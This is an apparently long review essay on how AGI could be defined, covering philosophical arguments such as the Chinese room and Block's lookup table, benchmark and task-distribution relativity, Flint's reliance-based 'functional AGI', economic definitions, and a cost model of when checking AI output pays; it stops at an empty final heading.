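Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) counts ten objections that Chen and colleagues address. Several of their replies describe a person or an imaginary being that lacks what the model lacks but still seems intelligent.

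| Objection to language models | Reply |
|---|---|
| They only recombine their training text | They can solve new, unpublished mathematical problems |
| They have no body | An alien who spoke to us only by radio would still seem intelligent |
| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when someone asked it a question |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if things were different |
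| They make things up | People have false memories and assert them confidently |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to get there is as good as one who took a year |

Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it biased to expect machines to do human tasks that require a body. The alien they imagine communicating by radio might be intelligent without meeting their definition. They could fix this by limiting the definition to mental tasks, as many people already do.

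The chess example is less convincing. The two masters are equally good at chess, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, and so presumably would Joscha Bach, who objects to how much models have to read. Chen and colleagues can define intelligence by the level a system reaches, but the example gives Chollet and Bach no reason to agree. Elisa Freschi similarly argues that an infant learns to speak from so little language that she must be recognizing patterns, while a model relies on the quantity of its data.

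Freschi also objects to the reply about false memories, arguing that models make a completely different kind of mistake from ours. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge is thin, and expects her errors to match those warnings, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This is a weak argument against general intelligence, since plenty of intelligent people are overconfident. The unpredictability matters much more to anyone deciding which of the model's answers to check.

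### The Chinese room and the lookup table

Other critics think good behaviour could never be enough. The most famous argument for this is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against his rules and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers. The people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does just what the man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

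The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this only moves the system inside his head.

The following year, Ned Block published a thought experiment about a simpler machine. Programmers write down and store every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers would have come from the programmers.

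Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible strings of 20 words, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are gibberish, but an hour's conversation runs to thousands of words, so the table would be too large to build even without the gibberish. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who used the lookup table to argue against Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous, says its size doesn't matter. If an unintelligent machine could give all the right answers even in principle, intelligence can't just mean giving the right answers.

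If Searle is right, no program understands anything merely by running, however it works inside, so nobody could find understanding by studying the program. Block's argument, by contrast, rules out only machines that get their answers in the wrong way. A machine that worked its answers out could still be intelligent, and someone could in principle check by examining how it works.

Maudlin also rejects the claim about double standards. He can normally recognize real fruit in a grocery shop at a glance. But if he knew that many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit, and that the shop might stock some, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, he argues, it matters that a human speaker has a human brain and that engineers built a language model. An inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from.

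Maudlin is right that this isn't prejudice. But the extra information only changes how much the behaviour proves, and a shopper who doubts the apple can always bite it. When another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough to convince him by itself, Maudlin said no, because of the lookup table. The lookup table is a good objection to a definition based on performance, but it can't explain what a real model is doing, because no computer could hold it. Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

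### Evidence about how models get their answers

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus gives the long version of a reply that he, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro wrote to the Nature comment. They argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. This doesn't show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else.

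They also describe a study Quattrociocchi worked on, in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The verdicts often matched, but people and models relied on different criteria. When the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm judgement, while models tended to answer confidently even if the material included a warning that the case was uncertain.

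This is more useful than a thought experiment because it concerns systems that exist. Still, the researchers found the difference by testing how models handled awkward cases. Someone who prefers a benchmark definition could add those cases to the benchmark, and a later model might pass. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difference that is also behavioural, a "knowing-doing gap" in which what a model writes about a situation is sometimes inconsistent with how it acts in one.

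A bolder claim is that models can only interpolate, or fill in the space between examples in their training data. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on Leiter Reports, another philosophy blog, finds it easy to imagine a model writing a Beatles song in the style of Webern, since its training data includes plenty of both. He sees no evidence that a model could come up with "Eleanor Rigby". Another commenter replies that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply outside toy examples, because the inputs to a large model can vary in so many ways at once that almost any new input counts as extrapolation. The same commenter adds that nobody can describe the range of a training set that includes much of the internet.

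The second commenter would rather look for the mechanisms inside the models. One example is the induction head, a small circuit that researchers at Anthropic found in language models. It looks back through the text for an earlier appearance of the current word, then predicts that the same word will follow it again. If a story introduces a character with the invented name Zorbin Quell, an induction head can help the model follow "Zorbin" with "Quell" a page later, even though the name never appeared in its training data. A store of memorized text couldn't do this. But an induction head is a long way from general intelligence, and finding one doesn't show which mechanisms count as reasoning.

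Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter from a later book by Agüera y Arcas, describes psychological experiments with questions that tempt people into quick, wrong answers. Chatbots tended to make the same mistakes, but avoided many of them when prompted to work step by step. The chapter suggests that intuition and careful reasoning may be a single system that can work in one step or several. If so, reasoning may not require a separate mechanism that language models lack.

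*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both the claim that models are already AGI and the claim that they understand nothing. It argues that they have substantial understanding, in a functional sense, within limited domains, but lack bodies, continuous learning and a stable internal state. This description alone doesn't settle whether the models are AGI, because that depends on whether general intelligence requires any of the things they lack.

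### General at which tasks?

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus rejects the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that general intelligence is a definite thing a model either has or lacks. His bigger objection is to the question Chen and colleagues ask. He considers human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, and the history of intelligence testing shows that people are tempted to treat them as one thing. The answer to the question may therefore be yes in one sense and no in another.

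Psychologists have had a version of this argument for decades. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor called *g*. Some think *g* is a real property of minds, while others think it only summarizes the correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds similar divisions among AI researchers, who have mostly argued without referring to the older debate.

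The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that even human intelligence is highly specialized rather than general, and that we fail to notice this because we consider only the problems we can imagine.

Angshul Majumdar develops a mathematical version of this idea in *The Relativity of AGI*. He defines AGI as a relationship between a system and four other things, written AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*). *A* is the system, *T* is the set of possible tasks, *μ* is the distribution of tasks (how likely each one is to come up), *Π* is the scoring method, and *B* is a budget of time, computing power and other resources. Majumdar argues that "*A* is AGI" has no definite meaning unless you specify *μ*.

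Suppose a test's pass mark is 80 per cent, and a system scores 95 per cent on written tasks and 20 per cent on visual ones. It averages 87.5 per cent and passes if nine tasks in ten are written, but the same system averages 57.5 per cent and fails if only half are.

We can't avoid choosing a distribution by giving every possible task equal weight, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. If all sequences of coin tosses are equally likely, you can't use the first 99 tosses to predict the hundredth any better than chance. A learner can only do better than chance when the world has patterns and the learner happens to favour the right kind. Requiring a system to pass under every distribution sets a standard that no human meets. Majumdar shows that a system's lowest possible average is its score on its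 worst task, so it would have to be good at everything.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a more principled choice in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and their formula gives simpler environments more weight. But how simple an environment looks depends partly on the language used to describe it, and somebody still has to choose that language.

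Majumdar's theorems prove less than he suggests. He shows that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the distribution of tasks by comparing a distribution that contains only a task the system does well with one that contains only a task it does badly. Nobody would use either to measure generality, so the proof doesn't show how often two sensible distributions would give different results. His proof also doesn't support his claim that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from being AGI. If the definition allows a system to fail 5 per cent of tasks and the system currently fails none, more than 5 per cent of the distribution has to change before it stops qualifying.

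Even so, people who talk about human-level intelligence must have some range of tasks in mind, presumably the problems an educated adult meets. That range comes from human life, so nobody could discover it by studying how a machine reasons. A reasoning criterion therefore needs a choice of tasks, just as a benchmark does, even though it was meant to depend only on the system.

### What would settle the dispute?

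Maudlin says we would need to know whether a system does something similar enough to what humans do. He admits that nobody yet understands how humans do it, so there is nothing precise to compare the system with.

Marcus and his colleagues list abilities that a machine could demonstrate: coping reliably with new situations, working across many environments and pursuing goals of its own. They trace these standards to earlier AGI research, including Ben Goertzel's emphasis on open-ended learning. It is hard to agree on when a machine has met them. By early 2026, AI systems had solved several of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Marcus and his colleagues replied that the systems had mainly searched through and recombined existing techniques. Mathematicians who used AI on these problems similarly said, in a passage quoted on Leiter Reports, that the right expert could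 easily have solved any of them. Nobody could say that of the Navier–Stokes problem, but even if OpenAI's proposed proof holds up, a critic can still say that the system recombined existing techniques, and a defender can reply that mathematicians do this too.

Meltem and Nevzat Subasioglu want to inspect a system's design rather than rely on its test scores. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, they share Chollet's worry that a high score may reflect only what a system saw in training. They list five features to look for, including a shared representation that combines the system's senses and the ability to revise its knowledge without retraining. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that higher benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence.

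Inspecting a system's design would settle whether it is AGI only for people who accept the Subasioglus' list of five features. The Subasioglus present their definition as a stipulation and leave open whether a system with all five would be truly intelligent. Chen and colleagues could object that the features are taken from human thinking and that an alien intelligence might have none of them. One of those colleagues, Leon Bergen, concedes that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable models. The Subasioglus see this lack of understanding as a reason to study mechanisms before making claims about general intelligence. Chen and colleagues think performance can show that a system is generally intelligent before anyone understands its mechanisms, much as people recognized intelligence in each other long before anyone knew about neurons.

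Majumdar adds that no computer program could correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This follows from Rice's theorem, a general result in computer science about the limits of predicting what programs do. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is AGI. Similarly, no program can tell whether every other program will eventually stop, but programmers often prove that particular programs will.

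Some arguments rule out a positive result before any system is tested. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that produce intelligence. Anyone who accepts this will treat every success as something less than AGI. Searle's Chinese room argument similarly keeps correct answers from counting as evidence of understanding, since the room's answers are perfect by design.

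People also disagree about what to inspect. One commenter on Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent, and sees no natural boundary between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between one conversation with GPT-5 and another. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 raised this question in practice, because anyone who wants to know how the system reasons has to decide whether the harness is part of it.

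Companies and their customers can't wait for philosophers to agree on these questions, and many don't need to. Another commenter on Leiter Reports, who works on computer vision, says that AI companies mostly care whether their models can replace people at work, not whether they are "humanly intelligent". He thinks the only effective way to find out is to watch the labour market. A reliance-based definition uses similar evidence, because a firm doesn't need a theory of reasoning to say whether its staff still check a model's work.

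## Defining AGI by whether people still check it

Pete Flint, a general partner at the venture capital firm NFX, thinks many people have already stopped checking AI's work. In NFX's essay *Functional AGI is Already Here*, online by 30 April 2026, he leaves consciousness and general reasoning to philosophers and researchers, and defines AGI by its users' behaviour: "AGI arrives when people stop auditing the intelligence and start relying on it." His typical user opens Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, before doing anything else at her desk. When a deadline is close, she asks AI before she searches the web, phones a colleague or thinks the problem through, and she gives this no more thought than she gives to using Google Maps. Flint claims that AI has become the default for most people, on most tasks, on most days.

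Flint calls this "functional AGI", a phrase others had used before him. In October 2025, Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, used it for systems that learn from real-world data and could automate much of today's work, according to *The economy doesn't need true AGI, says Replit CEO* (2025). Masad doubted that a breakthrough to true AGI was coming, but didn't think the economy needed one. Unlike Flint's definition, which depends on users' habits, Masad's depends on how much work the systems could do.

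### What Flint wants the definition for

Flint writes to help founders decide when to start a company. According to a theory he first set out in 2019, a start-up needs a technology that makes its product possible, costs low enough to make it affordable, and a public that is used to the idea. The public's readiness is the hardest to predict, because the figures that confirm a change in habits often come years later. Flint thinks people are now used to AI, so founders should build on that habit before the figures confirm it.

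Flint's main example is Google. The share of American adults who used the internet rose from 23 per cent in 1996 to 41 per cent in 1998, and older search engines such as AltaVista had taught many of them to look things up there. When Google arrived in 1998, it didn't have to teach them to search. Flint sees something similar in San Francisco, where Waymo's driverless taxis appeared to have overtaken Lyft in rides. Waymo was keeping about 33 per cent of its new customers, compared with 22 per cent for Uber and 14 per cent for Lyft. His last example is travel agents, whose number in the United States fell from 124,000 in 2000 to 65,000 in 2012. Online booking sites had existed since the mid-1990s, but travellers took years to prefer them.

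These examples give founders useful evidence that habits can change long after the technology does, but much weaker evidence that people stop checking. Someone who relies on Google to find a web page still has to decide whether to believe it. A traveller who used to leave everything to an agent now compares the hotels and enters the dates herself, so she may well check more than she used to. The taxis are the strongest example, since their passengers trust the software with their lives. But a passenger can't do much to check any driver, human or software, and she may assume that Waymo and the regulators have done it for her.

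### "Stop auditing" and "first line option"

Later in the essay, Flint explains functional AGI differently, as AI good enough to become "the first line option". A system can easily meet one of these criteria without the other. A solicitor might ask a model for the first draft of every contract and then read each clause twice, so AI is her first option but she still audits it. Conversely, most people let a spam filter hide some of their email without checking what it hid, though few of them chose the filter over another method.

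The "first option" criterion is much easier to meet, because a draft only has to be worth correcting. Most of Flint's evidence concerns this criterion. For example, he predicts that using old industry software will soon feel stupid when Claude can make you a perfect set of slides in an hour, but someone would presumably have to check the slides to know they were perfect. The auditing criterion is more interesting because, although people often adopt new tools, it would be new for them to stop checking the work of a machine that answers questions on almost any subject.

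Flint gives no figures for how often people check AI output, how often it is wrong, or how many of the mistakes they catch. His claim about most people on most tasks relies on readers recognizing it from their own experience, and readers of a newsletter for start-up founders probably use AI more than most people do.

Flint also distinguishes functional AGI from "true AGI", and thinks the arrival of functional AGI will probably matter more than the formal arrival of true AGI. Someone who denies that today's systems are AGI in the usual sense could therefore agree with nearly all of the essay. But his definition leaves out the word "functional", so anyone who reads only the definition will think he means AGI in general.

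### Reasons to judge AI by what its users do

One reason to define AGI by whether people still check its work is that tests stop being useful once AI systems reach the top score, as they nearly did on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. Users bring new tasks every day, so nobody has to design them. The definition also doesn't require philosophers to agree on what reasoning is.

Another reason is that people who bear the consequences of mistakes have an incentive to be careful. Suppose an accountant signs tax returns that a model prepared, without redoing the sums. She is risking her licence, so her behaviour is better evidence of her trust in the model than a survey answer would be. She has also seen hundreds of the model's returns for her own clients, including odd cases that a test designer might never think of. She may just be overworked, or lucky so far. But if careful people in many professions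 made the same choice for years, that would be substantial evidence that the model was good.

The effects of AI on society depend on how much people use it. A fairly good model used in every office might change millions of jobs, even if it is much less capable than a model that stays in a laboratory and changes no one's job.

Ajeya Cotra, who edits a newsletter on the future of AI, defends a different milestone partly on these grounds. She tries to avoid the term AGI, which she thinks "practically begs to be watered down". At the start of 2026 she proposed looking instead for a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This would be AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots they need, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Ability alone wouldn't be enough, because AIs that relied on people to build and repair power stations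 might be unable to keep the electricity on without them. Cotra considers the milestone's dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within about two years of being able to.

Cotra's argument only partly supports Flint. She asks whether AIs could manage without people, because she wants to forecast whether AI could take over the world, while Flint asks whether people feel able to leave AI unsupervised. Cotra's reason for expecting fast deployment is also specific to the AI industry, which is keen on new technology and lightly regulated. Hospitals and courts are more cautious about new technology and more heavily regulated, so a definition that depends on whether they still check AI's work could lag much further behind what the systems can do.

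### What a usable version has to specify

The criterion "people stop auditing" doesn't specify which people must stop, on which tasks, with how much at stake, or in what share of cases. Different choices can change whether a system counts as AGI.

A firm's staff might use a model to write 900 routine emails and 100 contracts in a month, sending 95 per cent of the emails unread but checking every contract. Of the 1,000 outputs, 855 go out unchecked, or 85.5 per cent, which suggests that the staff rely on the model. But if a bad email costs the firm $10 and a bad contract costs $10,000, all the outputs together put $1,009,000 at risk, and the unchecked ones account for $8,550 of this, or less than 1 per cent. The same behaviour gives very different results depending on whether outputs are counted equally or weighted by the cost of an error.

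Whose checking counts matters just as much. Flint ends with someone in a field such as law or manufacturing who brings ChatGPT a problem that needs a specialist. If she isn't a specialist, she has little chance of spotting a subtle mistake. She may never have checked the answers, so it would be odd to say that she has stopped. If her reliance counts as much as an expert's, the definition could be met first among the people least able to judge the system's work.

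Anyone using this definition also has to decide what counts as checking. A programmer may never read the code that a model writes but run 500 automated tests on it. An editor may read one article in 20, or ask a second model to look for errors in the first model's work. The programmer is clearly still checking, but it is less clear whether the editor is in either case.

A usable version of this definition might be that AGI has arrived when experienced workers in each of 50 listed occupations, who are held responsible for their own mistakes, use at least 90 per cent of a system's output without checking it, including output that could get them fired if it were wrong. Researchers could test this by watching people work. The numbers are arbitrary, as any pass mark would be. The list of occupations is a bigger problem, because choosing it means deciding which kinds of work matter, as a benchmark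 designer must when choosing tasks.

### Similar definitions

Flint's definition resembles Turing's prediction that educated people would come to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In both cases, people change their habits without settling the philosophical question, which Turing considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he didn't treat the change as proof that machines think.

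People may also adapt to AGI before they start calling it that. In the interview *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), OpenAI's chief futurist suggests that society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it, because most people have adapted to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years ago.

In *Toward a Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Shipper, who runs the newsletter and software company Every, describes AGI as "intelligence too valuable to shut off". By his definition, AGI arrives when it makes economic sense to keep your agent (an AI system that acts on its own towards a goal) running continuously. He compares AI to a small child, whose parents can leave it alone for seconds, then minutes, then hours. An agent worth leaving on would need, to some extent, to learn from experience, manage its memory, set and pursue goals, contact its user when necessary,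 and be reliable enough that nobody worries about what it is doing. Shipper deliberately sets no technical standard for any of these.

It is easier to observe whether someone leaves an agent on than whether they have really read its work. But Shipper moves between asking whether leaving an agent on makes economic sense and asking whether people actually do it, and the answers can differ. Both depend on the price of computing. It might be worth leaving on a mediocre agent at a penny a day but not a brilliant one at $1,000 an hour. Shipper calls his threshold "binary, irreversible, and immovable", but a price rise or an expensive accident could persuade people to switch their agents off again. In a comment on the essay at Every, Stefan Wirth points out that people already leave servers and fridges on all the time. Shipper could reply that a fridge lacks the five abilities, but then he would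 have to say how much of each ability an agent needs, which he wanted to avoid.

Sequoia, another venture capital firm, also describes its definition as functional. In the essay *2026*, its investors Pat Grady and Sonya Huang define AGI as "the ability to figure things out". This takes knowledge, the ability to reason with it, and the ability to keep trying until something works. Grady and Huang think coding agents recently added the last. They describe a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run his company's relations with outside developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, switches to conference talks on YouTube, looks up the speakers on Twitter, and picks out those who have been posting less and may be tired of their jobs. After 31 minutes, it has settled on one person and drafted an email.

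An agent could meet this definition without anyone trusting it. The founder might send the email immediately, or he might spend the afternoon checking whether the candidate is any good. Checking would be wise, since Grady and Huang admit that agents hallucinate, lose track of what they are doing, and sometimes confidently pursue the wrong approach. Their "litmus test" of whether you can hire an agent is closer to Flint's definition. But people might still check a hired agent's work, since employers supervise new staff too, sometimes for years.

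### Economic definitions

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, dates to 2018. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most valuable work. Such systems must be able to work without much supervision, but users decide whether to supervise them, so a system could meet this definition while people still check everything it does. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met the definition, but Cotra replied that the model still couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by OpenAI's chief executive, restates the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but leaves out the definition.

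The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objects that work loses much of its value once machines can do it, and people then find other work. Someone from 1,000 years ago would be surprised at how few of us farm, and wouldn't recognize "management consultant" or "rheumatologist" as jobs. Shipper similarly complains that the definition sets a target that keeps receding. One solution is to list the jobs that exist on a certain date and ignore any that appear later. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, avoids the problem by assuming that AGI makes it feasible to do *all* economically valuable work with computers, including new jobs. This is a much higher standard than OpenAI's definition, which requires only "most" of that work.

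In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which measures progress by the share of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. His examples, which the Foresight Institute reproduces, include roofer's helper, paralegal, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and he replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

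Nilsson first required AI programs to perform the jobs, but later asked only whether we would be able to automate them. *What is AGI?* (2013), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that he changed this partly because many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. His later test, like that of Morris and colleagues, is therefore about potential rather than deployment. MIRI suggests giving machines the vocational exams that people take, such as the written and driving tests for lorry drivers. Such exams are also a way to decide when to stop checking, since a driver who has passed can work without an examiner in the cab.

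| Definition | What has to happen | Must people use the system? | Could people still check everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFX, first version | People stop auditing AI | Yes | No |
| NFX, second version | People turn to AI first | Yes | Yes |
| Every | An agent is worth running all the time | Yes, if what counts is what people do | Yes |
| Sequoia | A system can figure things out | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | Systems outperform people at most valuable work | No | Yes |
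| Nilsson's final test | Machines could do people's jobs | No | Yes |

Only Flint's first version depends on whether people check an AI's work. Anyone using it can't cite the other definitions as support just because they also sound practical.

### Reliance without general intelligence

People rely on other narrow machines besides pocket calculators without checking their work. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) also gives the example of satellite navigation, which can't think in any meaningful sense but keeps track of where you are better than you do.

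Requiring reliance across many kinds of task would exclude both, but people can rely on a machine for many things without it having general ability. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" made by joining many narrow programs. A smartphone is already a little like this, with its calculator, maps, train times and translator. If it had several hundred more programs, all reliable, its owner might use it all day for almost everything she does without checking its work. MIRI would still say that a Kludge AI lacks general intelligence, because it couldn't necessarily use what it learned in one area to solve a problem in another.

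A defender of reliance-based definitions could count only tasks that nobody built the system to do. This would exclude the smartphone but not language models. But you could then no longer apply the definition just by watching the system's users, because you would also have to find out what its builders designed or trained it to do.

### General intelligence that people keep checking

The opposite problem follows from Morris and colleagues' objection to defining AGI by deployment. If the law permanently required doctors to review every diagnosis a system made, the system would never count as AGI under Flint's definition, however good it was.

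Accountants have auditors, novelists have editors, and programmers read each other's code, but nobody concludes that people whose work is checked lack general intelligence.

Flint's defenders could reply that many legal checks are only formalities. If doctors sign off on diagnoses without reading them, they have already stopped auditing in practice. If they do read them and still find mistakes, it is reasonable to say the system isn't ready. A harder case is a hospital where the law requires doctors to read every diagnosis carefully, and in ten years they never find a mistake. Flint's defenders have to say that functional AGI hasn't reached that hospital. They can accept this fairly comfortably, since they are describing how society uses AI, and in that hospital AI hasn't saved anyone the work of making a diagnosis.

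A better reply is to change the threshold, so that AGI arrives when people check an AI system no more than they would check a competent person doing the same job. The accountants and novelists are then no longer counterexamples, because the definition allows for checks on people's work. It also adjusts to the stakes, since hospitals already supervise surgery more closely than typing. Someone would have to decide which person counts as competent, but Morris and colleagues face the same problem with their percentiles. This is probably the most defensible definition based on reliance, although it must also require breadth to exclude calculators.

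### The danger of trusting incompetent machines

Dennett thinks that if a diagnostic system proves better than human experts, doctors have a moral duty to use it, whether or not it can think, and that a doctor who defied it would be inviting a malpractice suit. So in his view we can be right to rely on a machine that understands nothing, which is a problem for anyone who treats reliance as a sign of intelligence.

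Dennett worries about "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He expects this to happen gradually, because each step makes sense by itself and because people tend to credit machines with more understanding than the machines have. The event Flint celebrates as the arrival of AGI could therefore be the disaster Dennett fears. An observer who recorded only whether people had stopped checking couldn't tell the two apart.

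Dennett thinks we can safely hand machines the drudgery of thought if we don't deceive ourselves about their limits and if we keep our own skills. People who lose the skill to spot mistakes may stop looking for them. Under Flint's definition, the machine would then be closer to AGI, even if it hadn't improved.

In *Artifictional intelligence*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2018) calls excessive deference to stupid computers "the Surrender" and considers it a greater present danger than superhuman machines. One of his everyday examples, which Timms (2018) mentions in *Computer says*, a review of the book, is an airline ticketing system that failed to recognize "Harry" and "Harold" Collins as the same person. Another is customer-service workers who are less helpful than they could be because they mindlessly follow their computers' instructions. These workers rely on their computers and no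 longer check them, but nobody would take this as a sign that the computers are intelligent.

Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, complains that Collins hardly discusses the Surrender despite putting it in his subtitle. Baum adds that Collins ignores what psychologists have learned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Most of Collins's book argues that deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, can't master language unless machines take part in human society. Part of his evidence was that Google Translate garbled the cricketing phrase "I field at short leg". Language models have become far more fluent since then, which has weakened this part of his case. His warning about deference still applies, because people are probably more inclined to defer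 to a machine that writes well.

In *Stop Making Sense*, a short reply to Flint, Sean Taylor agrees that people's behaviour has changed but sees danger in relying on something without understanding what it does, or how or why it does it. Taken strictly, this objection would rule out most reliance on experts. Few patients understand how their anaesthetic works, for example, though they do have reason to think that somebody has tested it.

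Flint's defenders can answer the ticketing example by pointing out that Harry Collins, rather than the clerk who obeys the computer, misses the flight, and Collins would have overruled the machine at once. If the definition counts only the people harmed by errors, the clerk's deference is irrelevant. But this works only if those people find out about the errors, and someone who uses a model to plan her pension might not discover a mistake for 30 years.

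Another defence is that functional AGI is a social fact, like money. A banknote is money because people accept it, and chemists couldn't learn this by analysing the paper. Similarly, a system might be functional AGI simply because people treat it as a dependable source of mental work. This position is consistent and would explain why Flint can leave true AGI to others. However, people who hear "intelligence" will assume the system is competent, and its popularity doesn't show that it is.

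The most direct answer to Dennett and Collins is to count only warranted reliance, where the system makes few enough errors for what is at stake. This would exclude the misguided clerks and anyone who stopped checking from laziness or lost skill. But it gives up the main attraction of Flint's definition, that anyone could apply it by watching what people do. Someone would now have to measure how often the system is wrong and judge how serious its mistakes are.

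## When it makes sense to stop checking

How good a system has to be before people can sensibly stop checking it depends on the task. Suppose each output is wrong with probability *p*, and an error that nobody catches costs *L*. A check costs *c*, mostly in somebody's time, and has a probability *d* of catching an error if there is one. On average a check saves *p* × *d* × *L*, because it only helps if the output is wrong and the checker notices. Checking therefore pays when

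*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

and it makes sense to stop when *p* falls below *c* / (*d* × *L*).

If a bad email costs $20, a check costs $2 and checkers catch 80 per cent of errors, checking saves money only when the error rate is above 12.5 per cent. If a bad contract costs $50,000 and a check costs $200, with the same catch rate, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. A firm whose system makes errors 3 per cent of the time should therefore check the contracts but not the emails. For every 100 emails, checking would cost $200 and prevent $48 in losses. For every 100 contracts, it would cost $20,000 and prevent $120,000 in losses.

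*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field in a document, because errors in some fields cost more and some reviewers are better than others. Oddly, the rule also implies that checking is never worthwhile if a check costs more than the error it might prevent, however bad the system is.

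The error rate has to be for the task in question. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, gives the example of a model that was 93 per cent accurate across all the workflows tested but only 32 per cent accurate at reconciling statements. Anyone who stopped checking its reconciliations because of its average score would have made a serious mistake.

### What people reveal when they stop

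If a sensible person stops checking, an observer can infer only that she believes *p* is below her threshold. For the emails, this means she thinks the system is wrong less than one time in eight, which is weak evidence that it is reliable. Her behaviour is much better evidence when errors are expensive and checks are cheap and effective. If a lawyer could catch 95 per cent of errors in a $50,000 contract with a $20 check and skipped it, she would have to believe that fewer than one contract in 2,000 was wrong. This supports counting only experienced workers who answer for their own mistakes.

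However, the threshold can rise while the system stays the same. Suppose the lawyer gets out of practice and now catches only 10 per cent of errors. Her threshold for contracts rises from 0.5 to 4 per cent, so she should stop checking a system that is still wrong 3 per cent of the time. Other changes can have the same effect:

| What changes | Error rate | Threshold | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
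| Nothing | 3% | 0.5% | Yes |
| The system improves | 0.3% | 0.5% | No |
| The lawyer catches only 10% of errors | 3% | 4% | No |
| A backlog raises the cost of a check to $1,500 | 3% | 3.75% | No |
| The firm pays only $1,000 of the loss | 3% | 25% | No |

Someone who saw only that the lawyer had stopped checking couldn't tell which of these had happened. When she was good at checking, the average contract cost the firm $500 in checks and missed errors. Now that she has stopped, it costs $1,500. Because she has lost her skill, she is right not to spend another $200 on a nearly useless check. But by Flint's definition, the system has moved closer to AGI even though the firm's cost per contract has tripled.

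In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use a queue to model a team that reviews AI drafts, in which errors that escape review come back later as extra work. When the queue is long, an hour spent on one draft delays all the others. The team's best response is to let more low- and medium-risk drafts through unread and to spend less time on the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that this reduces scrutiny "precisely when it would matter the most", since the missed errors then make the queue longer.

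The lawyer could also stop using the system. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to give a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. If the lawyer could draft a sound contract herself for $1,000, she should do that rather than send out unchecked ones at an average loss of $1,500. Her continued unchecked use is therefore slightly better evidence, because she has turned down an alternative. But she may need the skill she has lost to draft contracts herself.

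Her decision also depends on her estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafts' error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let errors through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, but in none when it had the true rate. The reviewer was a language model, so the experiment illustrates the logic but does not show how people behave.

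### Why better systems may not produce better work

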